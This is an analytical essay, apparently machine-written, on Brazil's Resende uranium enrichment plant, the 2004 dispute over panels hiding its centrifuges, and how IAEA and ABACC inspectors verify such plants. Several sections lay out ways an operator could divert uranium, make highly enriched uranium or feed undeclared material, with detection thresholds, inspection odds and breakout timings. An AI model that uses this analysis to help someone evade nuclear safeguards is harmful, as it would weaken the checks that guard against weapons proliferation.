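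Brazil's caution was nevertheless normal for the industry. Urenco objected even to the circulation of a photograph of the interior of its Dutch plant, which researchers had found in the IAEA's image bank. The IAEA removed the photograph at Urenco's request, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Yet the safeguards system that governs Urenco's plants includes inspections inside the cascade area, whereas Brazil kept its machines from the inspectors as well as the public.

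Brazil had a practical argument for permanent covers. Squassoni and Fite report that it feared having only two hours to shield the sensitive parts before inspectors entered. In addition, some of ABACC's inspectors came from Argentina, which had its own enrichment programme.

### The Urenco allegation

In the Wisconsin Project's *Science* article, which so annoyed the Brazilian government, Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin wrote that Brazil was "more likely" hiding the origin of its centrifuges than a trade secret. They argued that Brazil had little reason to fear a leak because the IAEA had a long record of protecting commercial secrets. They also pointed to Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of MAN Technologie, a German firm that had developed centrifuges for Urenco. Brazil arrested Schaab in December 1996, when German authorities wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to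 Iraq. Palmer and Milhollin wrote that there was evidence that he and other experts had helped Brazil as well. They concluded that inspectors who saw the machines might discover that Urenco's design data had reached Brazil.

Palmer and Milhollin cite three reports about Schaab, all by Hibbs. Two, from December 1996 and March 1997, support their account of the arrest and the German case. Their statement that Schaab helped Brazil rests only on the third, from March 1998. They do not say what he supplied, when he supplied it, or whether the navy used it, and they cite no court finding on the point. The evidence that Schaab had Urenco's secrets is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those secrets reached Resende.

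Othon said that the navy first enriched uranium on 4 September 1982 and that its pilot plant at Aramar started up in February 1988. Help that arrived in the mid-1990s, around the time of the arrest, would have come too late for the basic machine but in time for an improved model at Resende. Earlier help could have shaped the original design.

The two main criticisms of Brazil, that its bearing was useless and that its centrifuge was stolen, are hard to reconcile. If Urenco dropped the double magnetic bearing, a centrifuge that uses one is not a straight copy of a Urenco production model. Brazil could still have combined a copied rotor with its own bearing, or taken the bearing idea from someone who knew about Urenco's experiments, but anyone who makes both criticisms has to say which part was stolen. Hibbs's December 2004 article, headlined "Bearing Design Prompted Brazil to Withhold Centrifuge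 Data From IAEA", supports Brazil's account of its motive, though not of the bearing's value.

Schaab's case also weakens the argument that Brazil had nothing to fear from inspectors. According to the German charge, an insider had sold a consortium's centrifuge designs to a foreign government. A country with a secret has to worry about each person who sees it and where that person works next, even if the IAEA has an excellent record as an institution.

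The evidence for a Pakistani connection was much thinner. Morrison traces the claim to Henry Sokolski, a former US defence official, who reportedly told a Brazilian newspaper that IAEA officials were speculating about technology from Khan's network. A Brazilian scientist called the allegation "absurd". Because the claim is speculation that Sokolski relayed through a newspaper, it should carry very little weight.

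### How Brazilian was the machine?

Eduardo Campos, the science minister, answered the critics by calling the technology "100 percent Brazilian". This was wrong about the equipment. Morrison cites research showing that Brazil delayed its 1987 announcement of success so it could secretly import key machinery, including a special West German lathe for making centrifuges. The navy's partner institute hired technicians trained in Germany and elsewhere. Dalaqua also reports that the programme acquired centrifuge parts abroad and imported 200 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride from China. David Albright, a physicist and former nuclear inspector, alleged that Germans had helped with an earlier Brazilian centrifuge.

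None of this rules out a Brazilian design, since a country can invent a machine and make the parts on foreign lathes. The domestic effort was substantial. Othon described obtaining 60 engineers and 120 technicians, the first third of them paid by São Paulo state, and a plan to train 40 people to master's level in the technologies the centrifuge needed. He said the team already had its concept for the machine and knew exactly which technologies to develop. That leaves open where the concept came from. Brazilians still treat the achievement as their own. *Em defesa da energia nuclear* (Vasconcelos, 2025), an interview with Renato Cotta, an engineer who worked on the project, calls the centrifuges national technology.

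Othon also said that he had moved the German centrifuges Brazil bought in the 1950s, which Patti says arrived in 1957, into his laboratory as cover. He expected word of the work to leak, and with the old machines on show he could calmly admit to studying centrifuges. Any expert who saw them would conclude that the navy was getting nowhere, because their design had never worked. His story suggests that he did not copy those machines. In telling it, he also admitted that, as head of the programme, he had once chosen what visitors would see in order to mislead them.

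The officials who defended Brazil in 2004 may not have known the full history. In 2005 Gonçalves told Pomper and Huntington that Brazil held a stock of imported uranium enriched to about 20%, but that he was "not quite sure" where it came from. His account makes it less likely that the navy had produced the 20% material that officials reportedly announced in 1989. In 2010 Othon described buying uranium of that enrichment from China for a research reactor, after the United States had refused to supply it. When the ship docked, he told the foreman that the cargo was porcelain for the president's wife.

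If both men were talking about the same material, Gonçalves, the president of the nuclear authority, could not or would not name the source of uranium under his supervision. His agency had once known the answer. By Othon's account, Rex Nazaré, who ran CNEN for most of the 1980s, confirmed during a presidential visit to China that Brazil could buy the uranium there. Gonçalves's assurances about the origin of the centrifuges may have been sincere, but they can't count for much if he knew so little of the secret programme's history.

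### The navy's reasons

The navy had covered its centrifuges before Resende existed. Gonçalves told Braun that the pilot plant at Aramar had "the same panels", that inspectors had accepted them, and that the IAEA changed its mind only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Wisconsin Project, which was not sympathetic to Brazil's case, confirms that the agency had let the navy shield a group of centrifuges there for several years. Brazil therefore did not invent the secrecy for the 2004 dispute. But Aramar was a naval research site with no fuel business, so the navy did not start covering the machines because of commercial competition.

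The Brazilian navy wanted the technology for a submarine. A presentation it gave to Congress in 2025 still lists mastery of the fuel cycle as part of the navy's own nuclear programme. Resende could not lawfully make the submarine's fuel, because its licence limited enrichment to 5% and, according to Gonçalves, the submarine needed 18 or 19%. But inspectors who studied Resende's centrifuges would have learned about technology that the navy's most ambitious project depended on. A navy would normally resist that even if no company wanted to buy the design.

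Foreign refusals had also given the centrifuge a political meaning. In 1954 Washington prohibited a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2015). Dalaqua argues that the centrifuges later allowed the people who built them to win support for their policies by appealing to "nuclear autonomy". She quotes a line from a 2006 article that Othon co-wrote, "Tecnologia própria é independência" (one's own technology is independence).

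The military cared a great deal about getting credit for the enrichment breakthrough. When the government announced it in 1987, the head of CNEN wanted nothing military to appear at the ceremony. By Othon's account, the navy minister, Henrique Sabóia, called the event a farce and complained to President Sarney, who calmed him down. The next day, a newspaper reported that the minister had claimed the navy was the "father of the child".

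Brazil could have covered the centrifuges to protect its national prestige by hiding a borrowed design that had nothing to do with a weapon. Pride alone is a weak reason to cover a machine, because people usually show off what they are proud of, but a foreign design would have embarrassed Brazil's leaders at home. Morrison reports a suspicion that they oversold the programme as home-grown because it depended on public approval and continued funding. A foreign origin would probably not have broken Brazil's safeguards agreement, which covers nuclear material and the design of plants, not who invented the equipment. Any early foreign help would also have come before Brazil accepted those safeguards or joined the NPT.

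The navy's secrecy seems to me the best explanation for the panels, because no other explanation accounts for Aramar. The trade argument was probably partly true, and it was the one the treaties recognised. Article 4 of the Quadripartite Agreement protects "technological secrets", whereas it would have been awkward for Brazil to say it was keeping foreigners out of a civilian plant to protect a naval project. Dirceu, Lula's former chief of staff, combined the two reasons when he called the design "strategic intellectual property".

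### Judging a secret without seeing it

Inspectors could not test Brazil's explanation by looking at the panels, because Brazil would have put them up whether its design was original or copied. By Bayes's rule, an outsider who sees the panels should multiply the earlier odds of an original design versus a copied one by P(panels | original) / P(panels | copied). A government would very probably cover a valuable original and would be about as likely to cover an embarrassing copy, so this ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

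Someone could tell whether Brazil's centrifuge was an original or a copy only by examining it and comparing it with Urenco's designs. But the people who know those designs well enough work for Urenco or used to, and Urenco is the competitor from whom Brazil said it needed protection. If the centrifuge was original, letting those people examine it would have done the damage that Brazil said it feared.

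Indirect tests can settle only part of the question. An independent engineer could check the 25% figure without opening a machine by measuring the plant's electricity use against its output. But a good result would not show who designed the centrifuge, since it could be a copy of an efficient Urenco model. An owner may also want to hide the output per machine.

Another test is whether the owner covers more than it says is secret. Brazil said the bearings were secret, but according to Morrison the panels also hid the casings, which seems excessive. Brazil could reply that a casing's shape reveals something about the bearing inside. That may well be true, but an inspector who has not seen the casing cannot tell. The shape would also help an investigator recognise a Urenco machine.

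The IAEA could do its job without determining Brazil's true reason for covering the centrifuges. The Quadripartite Agreement does not require a technological secret to be original, profitable or honestly acquired, and a stolen centrifuge design would need guarding at least as carefully as an invented one, because it could help another country to enrich uranium. Whatever the reason, the agency had to find out whether it could account for the uranium and verify the plant's design with the machines covered.

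## What can inspectors establish without seeing the centrifuges?

Inspectors can check most of what matters at an enrichment plant without seeing the centrifuges. They can weigh and sample the steel cylinders that carry uranium in and out, and dust from the cascade area shows whether anyone has made highly enriched uranium there. Covered centrifuges are a bigger problem when inspectors suspect the plant is processing uranium missing from its records. To rule that out, they have to trace the pipes around the centrifuges, and it helps to know how much the machines can enrich.

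### Three ways to cheat

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for engineers, lists three things that inspectors must detect in time. An operator could remove some of the declared uranium and falsify the records. It could use the plant to make highly enriched uranium. Or it could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to the usual level and take it away, without touching the declared uranium.

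According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 75 kg of uranium-235 in natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium (LEU) within a year, and the production and diversion of 25 kg in highly enriched uranium (HEU) within a month. The deadline for LEU is longer because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. A country that diverted LEU from Resende would have to do that somewhere else. In Brazil the obvious place was Aramar, where inspectors were also making surprise visits. The document gives no amount for undeclared feed, which the IAEA treats as misuse of the plant.

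### Following the declared uranium

Uranium hexafluoride is solid at room temperature, so it travels in cylinders. A large feed cylinder holds about 12.5 tonnes of the compound, of which about 8.4 tonnes is uranium. A standard product cylinder holds about 1.5 tonnes of uranium, which at 4% enrichment includes about 60 kg of uranium-235. A thief would therefore need more than one full product cylinder to reach 75 kg.

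The operator's scales are normally accurate to about 0.01% of the total weight. Inspectors check them with portable load cells, which have errors of 1 to 5%. To estimate the enrichment inside a cylinder, they first measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound, because thicker steel absorbs more gamma rays, and then hold a gamma-ray detector against the cylinder. For the most accurate result, they send a sample to a laboratory. They then seal the cylinders they have checked so that they needn't measure the contents again.

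At a large plant inspectors can't measure everything, so they choose cylinders at random. According to the IAEA, the operator should make the whole flow available for checking, and inspectors should verify at least 20% of it. Some plants use an electronic "mailbox". The operator enters each cylinder's details in a record that it cannot change later, then leaves the cylinder in place for an agreed time in case inspectors pick it. The operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows which ones inspectors will test.

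Resende's first stage was so small that inspectors would hardly need to sample its output. If it could do 20,000 separative work units a year, as Palmer and Milhollin assumed in the Wisconsin Project's article, it would make about 3.8 tonnes of 4% uranium a year, enough to fill two or three product cylinders, and inspectors could check them all.

Cameras also help, mostly at the stations where staff connect cylinders to the plant's pipes. Durst and colleagues note that operators and governments do not usually allow them in the cascade halls. In 2004 the IAEA supplied four cameras for Resende, and technicians temporarily installed two of them at the feed and withdrawal station. Neither the cameras nor the work on the cylinders requires seeing the centrifuges.

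### A material balance for a plant like Resende

Inspectors then compare what went in with what came out. Material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock. Suppose a plant receives 200 tonnes of natural uranium in a year and ends with the same stock it started with. Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, so the feed contains about 1,420 kg of that isotope. If the plant enriches the product to 4% and leaves 0.3% in the tails, it produces 22.2 tonnes of product containing 889 kg of uranium-235 and 177.8 tonnes of tails containing 533 kg. Together these match the amount in the feed, so the calculated material unaccounted for is zero.

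Measurements never match exactly. For planning, the IAEA usually assumes that the whole balance at an enrichment plant has an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 0.2% of throughput, which here is 2.8 kg. If the books showed 4 kg missing, an inspector would have no reason to worry.

Inspectors can rely on noticing a loss only if it is more than three times the standard deviation. If they raise an alarm whenever more than 1.65 standard deviations seem to be missing, an honest plant will set it off 5% of the time. For them to have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss, it must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, or about 3.3 in all. In the example this is 9.4 kg, about an eighth of the 75 kg that the IAEA wants to detect. Even if the uncertainty were 1% instead of 0.2%, inspectors could expect to notice a loss of 47 kg.

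Palmer and Milhollin had warned that with the machines shielded, inspectors could only measure input and output and calculate the material unaccounted for, which at Resende could be "considerable". It had been fairly small at the navy's pilot plant, they wrote, because that plant had few centrifuges. The table shows the results of the same method for the three capacities in their article, with their estimates of how many bombs each could supply.

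| Capacity (separative work units a year) | Natural uranium feed | Uranium-235 in the feed | Uncertainty at 0.2% | Loss that inspectors would probably notice | Bombs a year, according to the Wisconsin Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (first stage) | 34 tonnes | 243 kg | 0.5 kg | 1.6 kg | 5 to 6 |
| 100,000 (expected by 2010) | 171 tonnes | 1,213 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 26 to 31 |
| 200,000 (expected by 2014) | 341 tonnes | 2,426 kg | 4.9 kg | 16 kg | 53 to 63 |

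They were right that the unexplained amount grows with the plant, but at Resende it would have stayed far below a significant quantity. Under these assumptions, an annual balance would miss a loss of 75 kg only at a plant of about 940,000 units a year or more, nearly five times the largest size they considered. Such plants exist elsewhere. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory describes a reference plant with eight sections that each do 500,000 units a year. There, one standard deviation would be 97 kg, so a balance alone would be of little use.

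Little uranium can go unaccounted for inside the centrifuges, also because they contain only thin gas. The IAEA notes that the flow through an enrichment plant in one accounting period greatly exceeds the amount in process. Some uranium settles on pipes and valves, especially in a new plant, where the gas reacts with clean metal surfaces. An honest operator's accounts could therefore show a small shortage in the plant's first year.

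The balance has weaknesses that Palmer and Milhollin did not mention. It works only if the measurements are true, which is why inspectors weigh cylinders and take samples of their own. Someone could also take a few kilograms a year over many years. The IAEA keeps a running total of the differences to catch this, but if the same small error recurs every year, the uncertainty in the total grows. At the 200-tonne plant, that uncertainty would reach 28 kg after ten years.

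According to Durst and colleagues, if the differences approach 75 kg, the IAEA may recheck cylinders and look for uranium stuck in the cascade hall, the chemical traps and the waste. If they stay at or above that level, it may declare an anomaly and report it to its Board. Panels could hinder the search of the cascade hall, where inspectors would want to take measurements close to the equipment. So shielding has little effect on the routine balance but can make a large discrepancy harder to investigate.

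### Finding highly enriched uranium

An operator could make HEU by re-piping a cascade or by feeding the product through again. Inspectors could not detect either by looking at the centrifuges, because a centrifuge looks the same from outside whether it is handling 4% or 60% uranium. The evidence is in the pipes, the gas they carry and the particles that escape from them.

Inspectors have used environmental sampling at enrichment plants since 1996. They wipe surfaces in the cascade area and send the cloths to a laboratory, which measures the enrichment of individual particles. A little gas escapes when staff connect cylinders or repair equipment, and it leaves particles that are hard to clean away. Inspectors need to enter the area, but they don't need to see the centrifuges, because they can wipe the outside of the panels instead of the casings behind them. ABACC and the IAEA took their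 first samples at Resende in 2004, which gave them a baseline for later comparison. Laboratory analysis of these samples is precise but slow and expensive, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Instruments on the pipes are quicker. The IAEA has used a continuous enrichment monitor, which checks the product pipe leaving a cascade for HEU, though Durst and colleagues wrote in 2009 that it had seen limited use in the field. Engineers are still improving such devices. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* describes a prototype gas sensor from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory. Palmer and Milhollin were worried about HEU when they estimated how many bombs the plant could supply. They assumed 3,500 separative work units per bomb, enough to make 16 kg of uranium enriched to 93.5% from about 3,000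 kg of natural uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90%, takes about 5,400 units, so the first stage could make between three and four such quantities a year. This estimate is lower mainly because it allows more uranium per bomb.

The time a country needs to make its first bomb matters more to inspectors than its yearly total, and a country with a stock of reactor fuel would start with most of the work done. With about 580 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, it would need only about 1,200 more units of enrichment work to produce the IAEA's significant quantity. That would take the plant's first stage 22 days, or a little over two days at 200,000 units a year. These are minimum times, because the operator would also have to rearrange the pipes and bring the cascades back to steady operation.

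Twenty-two days is less than the IAEA's one-month deadline. Durst and colleagues give six a year as the top of their range for short-notice inspections. If inspectors made six visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one would fall within a given 22-day period would be about 31%. Later visits could still find particles, but by then the uranium might be gone. The IAEA accepts that an operator might need less time than the agency once assumed. Inspectors would get earlier warning by visiting more often and leaving instruments on the pipes, but not by uncovering the centrifuges.

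### How inspectors got into the cascade hall

Western operators were also reluctant to let inspectors near their centrifuges. In June 1972, an IAEA working group on enrichment plants in Vienna emphasised techniques that could be used at the perimeter, outside the cascade area, because it expected operators to refuse entry on commercial or security grounds. In 2003, ABACC and Brazil agreed on a similar approach for Resende.

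The IAEA had tried inspecting a centrifuge plant from outside and found this inadequate. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former inspector recalls that the operator refused to let inspectors into the Urenco plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. They could work outside the plant, he says, but "you can't provide any assurances of non diversion or no higher enrichment." The dispute led to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which the six countries involved in centrifuge enrichment (Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany, the United States, Japan and Australia) negotiated with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate.

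On 4 February 1983 the project concluded that inspectors should have limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade areas, as well as working outside them. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the participants thought this would meet the IAEA's aims and minimise the risk to sensitive information. They also wanted the same approach in every country with the technology, so that no company would have to show its rivals' inspectors more than the others did.

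Under this approach, a limited number of times a year, inspectors may ask without warning to enter the cascade hall, and the operator must let them in within two hours. Inside, they look for changes to the pipework, new valves and unexpected points for withdrawing gas. They can take measurements and, at some plants, samples. The two hours give staff time to cover sensitive equipment and finish delicate work. That is too little time to rebuild a cascade rearranged to make HEU, but perhaps enough to disconnect a single cylinder and wheel it away.

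Brazil's reported fear that it could not cover its machines in time was reasonable if each one needed its own cover. The first module at Resende was to have four cascades. A single cascade in PPPL's reference plant has 1,000 centrifuges, so staff would have to cover more than eight a minute to finish in two hours. Resende's cascades may have been much smaller, but the difficulty explains why an operator would prefer panels that stay in place. Fixed panels also let inspectors arrive at any time, because staff don't have to cover the machines first.

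However, the European operators had managed with the rule for two decades because the sensitive parts of an ordinary centrifuge are inside its casing, and an inspector walking past sees mostly pipes and cylinders. Brazil argued for a different arrangement on the grounds that even the outside of its machines revealed the design, but only someone who had seen them could have judged whether that was true.

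The rule gave the IAEA a strong argument against the plan that ABACC and Brazil agreed in September 2003, because the agency had already learned at Almelo that work at the perimeter was not enough. It gave a weaker argument for seeing the centrifuges, since the purpose of entering the hall was to check connections. In a guide that Brazil and other countries helped with, the IAEA now advises operators to plan inspection routes that show inspectors the piping they need to see while keeping proprietary technology out of sight. It allows curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a spot won't protect the secret.

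### The neutron tests at Aramar

Besides blocking the view of the centrifuges, the panels at Resende raised a more specific worry that someone could hide a cylinder behind them and connect it directly to the cascade. The navy's site at Aramar was a good place to test safeguards against this, since Brazil said similar panels were already in place there.

In 2004 technicians from ABACC and the IAEA completed the final tests of a new "go/no-go" system at Aramar, according to ABACC's *2004 Annual Report*. A go/no-go measurement gives a yes-or-no result on one question, so inspectors can use it without learning how well a cascade performs. The technicians used slab-shaped neutron detectors in the cascade area and software to interpret the readings. They took passive measurements, which count the neutrons that the uranium gives off, and active ones, which send neutrons from a separate source through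 the equipment and record how many get through.

Uranium hexafluoride gives off neutrons because alpha particles from the uranium strike the fluorine around it. These neutrons pass through metal much more easily than the gamma rays that inspectors use on cylinders. The thin gas in a running cascade produces few neutrons, while a cylinder full of solid hexafluoride produces many, so a detector outside a panel could detect a cylinder behind it. A cheat might shield the cylinder, but inspectors could detect the shielding because it would also block neutrons from their own source. The agencies seem to have considered this trick, because a training course on unannounced inspections that September included a simulation of a shielded cylinder.

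ABACC called the results satisfactory, and inspectors used the equipment on unannounced visits in June 2004. ABACC made four unannounced inspections at Aramar that year, all with the IAEA, three at the enrichment laboratory and one at the demonstration plant. The IAEA also started a fifth without ABACC, which shows that it could send inspectors without going through ABACC or Brazil's own officials when it wished.

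These tests are good evidence that inspectors can learn something useful through a panel, but weaker evidence about Resende. ABACC rated its own system "satisfactory" and gave no figures for missed cylinders or false alarms. A larger hall would also take longer to scan, which matters on a short visit. In 2010 Peixoto listed the slab detector among the agencies' shared equipment for Aramar, but the item he listed for the commercial plant at Resende was a camera system. So the agencies may never have made neutron scans a routine part of inspections there.

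### Uranium that never enters the books

Palmer and Milhollin made a much better argument earlier in the same article. They wrote that with a screen in place, it would be hard to be sure that the centrifuges were not connected to a hidden supply of uranium. Brazil could stockpile the extra product while the inspectors believed that the plant was less efficient than it was. No rule required Brazil to enrich a particular amount, so a low declared output would not look suspicious.

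A material balance cannot detect this, because it covers only the uranium that the operator has declared. Suppose that the first stage at Resende could do 25,000 units a year and Brazil declared 20,000. The spare 5,000 units could turn about 8.5 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium, roughly one large feed cylinder, into 950 kg of 4% uranium containing 38 kg of uranium-235. That is half a significant quantity each year. If Brazil used the same spare capacity to make HEU, it would get about nine-tenths of a significant quantity a year. Either way, the declared balance would still close, and every cylinder that inspectors weighed would match Brazil's declarations.

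Brazilian officials were said to be claiming a 25% improvement for their machines, the same size as the excess in this example. The officials may have meant only lower costs. But an inspector who heard claims about the efficiency of a centrifuge that no outsider could examine had reason to wonder how much uranium it could enrich.

Swipe samples would not reveal hidden product at the usual enrichment, because its particles would look the same as those from declared product. Inspectors at some plants therefore add a balance of separative work. They calculate how much work the declared feed, product and tails represent, and compare it with the plant's designed capacity. If the capacity is much larger, the difference has to be explained. The check depends on an accurate capacity figure, which normally comes from the operator.

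A plant's capacity is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the output of each. Inspectors can work out the maximum number even if panels hide the machines. In 2004, inspectors from ABACC and the IAEA watched workers pour the concrete for the centrifuge bases of Resende's second module, and the number of bases limits how many centrifuges can be installed. The output of each machine is harder to establish. Watching the plant run only gives a minimum, because the operator can run it below full capacity during an inspection.

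Seeing the machines would help inspectors estimate their capacity. The height of the casing limits the length of the rotor, and an expert could use that to tell a modest machine from a powerful one. But inspectors still could not see the rotor's speed, which also affects output, so even with every panel removed they would have only a rough idea of the capacity. To measure it properly, they would need to know the centrifuge's performance, which is among the things a commercial operator most wants to hide.

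Inspectors can instead look for the connection itself. Hidden uranium has to enter the cascade, and the product and tails have to leave it, through pipes or by way of cylinders close to the machines. If inspectors can account for every pipe that crosses the edge of the panels and be sure that no cylinder stands behind them, they don't need to know how powerful the centrifuges are. For pipes that run through places inspectors cannot reach, the IAEA recommends continuous lengths without valves, alarmed access panels and, if necessary, cameras. The neutron tests at Aramar could address the risk of a hidden cylinder.

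To enrich uranium secretly, Brazil would also have needed several tonnes of undeclared uranium hexafluoride a year, which would have been difficult to obtain. In 2005 it was still sending its mined uranium abroad for conversion into hexafluoride, according to Squassoni and Fite, and was only building a pilot conversion plant at Iperó. Brazil would have had to hide any secret conversion plant as well, but inspectors had limited powers to look for one outside the declared sites because Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol.

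Squassoni and Fite report that IAEA officials were confident in their approach at Resende, which added surveillance and other controls at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascades. Those controls work well for the flow that the operator declares. To rule out a hidden connection behind the panels, inspectors also had to know how the pipes ran between the machines. Brazil lowered the panels slightly in October 2004, but inspectors still could not see enough and used photographs for the rest.

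## What did the compromise allow, and how has it worked since?

The IAEA does not publish the safeguards approaches it negotiates for individual plants, so outsiders must piece together the terms for Resende. The firmest evidence comes from ABACC, whose inspectors use the arrangement, in its report for 2004, its *Annual Report 2005* and its *Annual Report 2006*. ABACC's account of the settlement omits the panels, which are known mainly from one Brazilian official who spoke to the press anonymously.

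| Term | Source | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors do not see the centrifuges | ABACC | Confirmed |
| Panels about two metres high stay in place, and Brazil lowers them slightly | NotiEn, citing the unnamed official | Brazil's proposal of September 2004 |
| Inspectors see pipes and valves | Arms Control Association | Reported of the October 2004 visit |
| Inspectors check the first cascade's design with photographs | ABACC | Confirmed for November 2004 |
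| Inspectors take swipe samples as a baseline | ABACC | Confirmed for 2004 |
| Cameras watch the feed and withdrawal station | ABACC | Confirmed, with two temporary cameras at first |
| Inspectors may arrive unannounced | ABACC | Confirmed, in force from September 2006 |
| Brazil redesigns the casings of later modules | Trade press | A reported plan |

The panels had to be lowered only a little, because the gas pipes in most centrifuges enter at the top of the casing and come into view before the machine itself. Reports of the October visit are consistent with this, but they don't prove that Brazil kept the panels at the lower height afterwards.

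The reported redesign of the casings would have mattered more. Brazil said that even the outside of its machines revealed their design. If later centrifuges had casings that revealed nothing, INB could leave them uncovered and inspectors could walk past them as they do in European plants. ABACC's accounts of its work at Resende in 2005 and 2006 describe cameras, seals and inspections in some detail but mention no new casings. Brazil may have intended the redesign, but there is no confirmation that it happened.

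### Checking a cascade from photographs

To verify the design at Resende, inspectors had to confirm how the pipes joined the centrifuges into a cascade, but they could see only part of this with the panels lowered. In 2004 ABACC and the IAEA made a technical visit to look for another way to check what Brazil had declared. In November they tested and approved what ABACC calls "a method based on the use of photographs".

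ABACC doesn't describe the method further, but its appeal is that a photographer can choose an angle that shows the pipes and leaves out the machine, while nobody can control the view of an inspector standing in the room that way. However, a photograph can be edited, or can show a different cascade or the right cascade on a different day. Inspectors could guard against this by choosing the camera positions themselves, using their own camera, placing a numbered tag in each shot and watching while someone takes it. They could also leave a sealed set of prints at the plant. The method's value depends almost entirely on such precautions, and nothing public shows which of them the agencies took.

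Photographs let an inspector who returns a year later compare the pipes with the earlier pictures and notice a new valve or an extra branch, without relying on a colleague's memory. But a picture framed to leave out the centrifuge also leaves out anything attached to it below the frame, such as a hose to a small cylinder. Photographs are therefore more useful for checking the declared pipework than for detecting hidden feed, for which the agencies had been testing neutron detectors at Aramar.

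ABACC called the result an "initial verification", and it covered only the first cascade. Inspectors had to check the design of every cascade INB added later, so the method had to work repeatedly.

The photographs also could not show whose design the centrifuges were. That question became slightly more awkward for Brazil during the negotiations, when NotiEn reported in October 2004 that the Brazilian navy had admitted that Karl-Heinz Schaab had worked on "ultrasecret" projects for the military. Schaab, a former employee of a Urenco contractor, was wanted in Germany. The report does not say that the projects involved centrifuges.

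### The plant started before the rules were finished

According to the Arms Control Association, science minister Eduardo Campos had said that Resende would begin by enriching small amounts of uranium in a trial phase of six to eight months. The inspectors used the trial to set up their equipment. ABACC installed its permanent camera system in April 2005 and adjusted it over several visits. The system kept separate records for ordinary and unannounced inspections. During the tests, the IAEA ran three of its own cameras as a backup, connected separately from the network.

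This backup was sensible, because inspectors cannot recover what a failed camera missed, and they rely more on cameras at a plant where they may not look at the centrifuges. In the same year, inspectors at the navy's two enrichment units at Aramar found faults in an older camera system, though ABACC said the faults had not affected the results.

In September 2005 the agencies took their first physical inventory at Resende, measuring the uranium on site and comparing it with the plant's records. They also checked the design again. ABACC treated this as the end of commissioning and the start of routine operation. The plant also gained a room where inspectors could review the camera images, with protection for confidential information.

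The parties did not approve the full safeguards approach until 23 March 2006, six months after the cascade began routine operation. According to ABACC, its secretary, Antonio Oliveira, and Herman Nackaerts of the IAEA signed it at a meeting that included officials from CNEN, INB and the navy's technology centre. The government inaugurated the plant that May. The rules for unannounced inspections took effect only in September, and inspectors made the first such visit in November 2006, 14 months after routine operation began.

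ABACC's figures confirm that there were no earlier surprise visits in 2005. It counted six unannounced inspections in Brazil that year, three at each of the navy's units at Aramar, which leaves none for Resende. What Resende had was a rehearsal in December. The inspectors used it to let INB adjust its internal procedures, to train staff and to write detailed instructions so that the real inspections could start as soon as possible. (The English version of the report has "as brief as possible", which mistranslates the Portuguese and would have described a very different kind of inspection.)

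Surprise visits are the main way to catch an operator who re-pipes a cascade to make highly enriched uranium, so their absence was a weakness. The risk was small, though, because there was so little enrichment capacity to misuse. If the four cascades planned for the first module shared the 20,000 separative work units a year that the Wisconsin Project assumed, one cascade could do about 5,000. It would need about 13 months to make the IAEA's significant quantity of weapon-grade material from natural uranium, or about three months from reactor fuel enriched to 5%. Both are longer than the one month within which the IAEA aims to detect such a diversion, and ordinary inspections and cameras were already operating. With ten cascades, the lack of surprise visits would have been much more serious.

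Inspectors also had to be trained to carry out the settlement. In 2006 ABACC, the IAEA and CNEN ran their first course on inspecting Resende, for the IAEA's inspectors and ABACC's Argentine ones. Staff from CNEN and from INB, the plant's operator, attended as observers. INB's attendance was useful because an unannounced inspection goes wrong if the guards at the gate don't know what to do. INB also learned how the inspectors planned to work, although the two sides had already agreed on the procedures.

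### A plant that grew slowly

INB has added cascades one at a time, and the first phase of the plant now has ten. They can meet roughly 70% of the needs of Angra-1, the smaller of Brazil's two working reactors. Angra-1 produces about 640 megawatts, so Resende can supply enough for a reactor of about 450 megawatts. Squassoni and Fite wrote in 2005 that the plant was meant to supply a 1,000-megawatt reactor and be finished by 2015. More than a decade later, it has less than half the intended capacity.

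The plant's slow growth has helped the inspectors. Its capacity falls between the smallest and middle capacities in the Wisconsin Project's forecast, and at that size an annual material balance would reveal losses far smaller than the IAEA needs to detect. The agencies have also had years to check each cascade before the next one arrived. Nobody has yet tested the arrangement at the scale that worried its critics in 2004.

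The extra work for inspectors was modest at first. ABACC spent 133 inspector-days in Brazil in 2004, 155 in 2005 and 149 in 2006, across all the country's nuclear sites. It attributed the 2005 rise in Brazil and Argentina combined to new plants and equipment. For 2007, ABACC expected Resende to require a "significant inspection effort" as more cascades started up.

Surprise visits seem to have become more common, though ABACC's figures don't show where. ABACC had made more than 350 unannounced inspections in Brazil and Argentina by April 2025, an average of ten to eleven a year since it began inspecting. It made seven in 2005 and eight in 2006. Some of the increase may come from fuel factories, where ABACC and the IAEA were already negotiating a system of random, short-notice visits in 2006. Inspectors from the two agencies were still training together at Resende in 2025.

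The agencies also reduced the risk that undeclared uranium hexafluoride would reach the enrichment plant. The most obvious place to make it was the navy's new conversion unit. In February 2006 inspectors checked the design of that unit, and of the building for the navy's prototype reactor, for the first time. Inspectors can account for what a conversion plant makes if they know its design before it handles any uranium.

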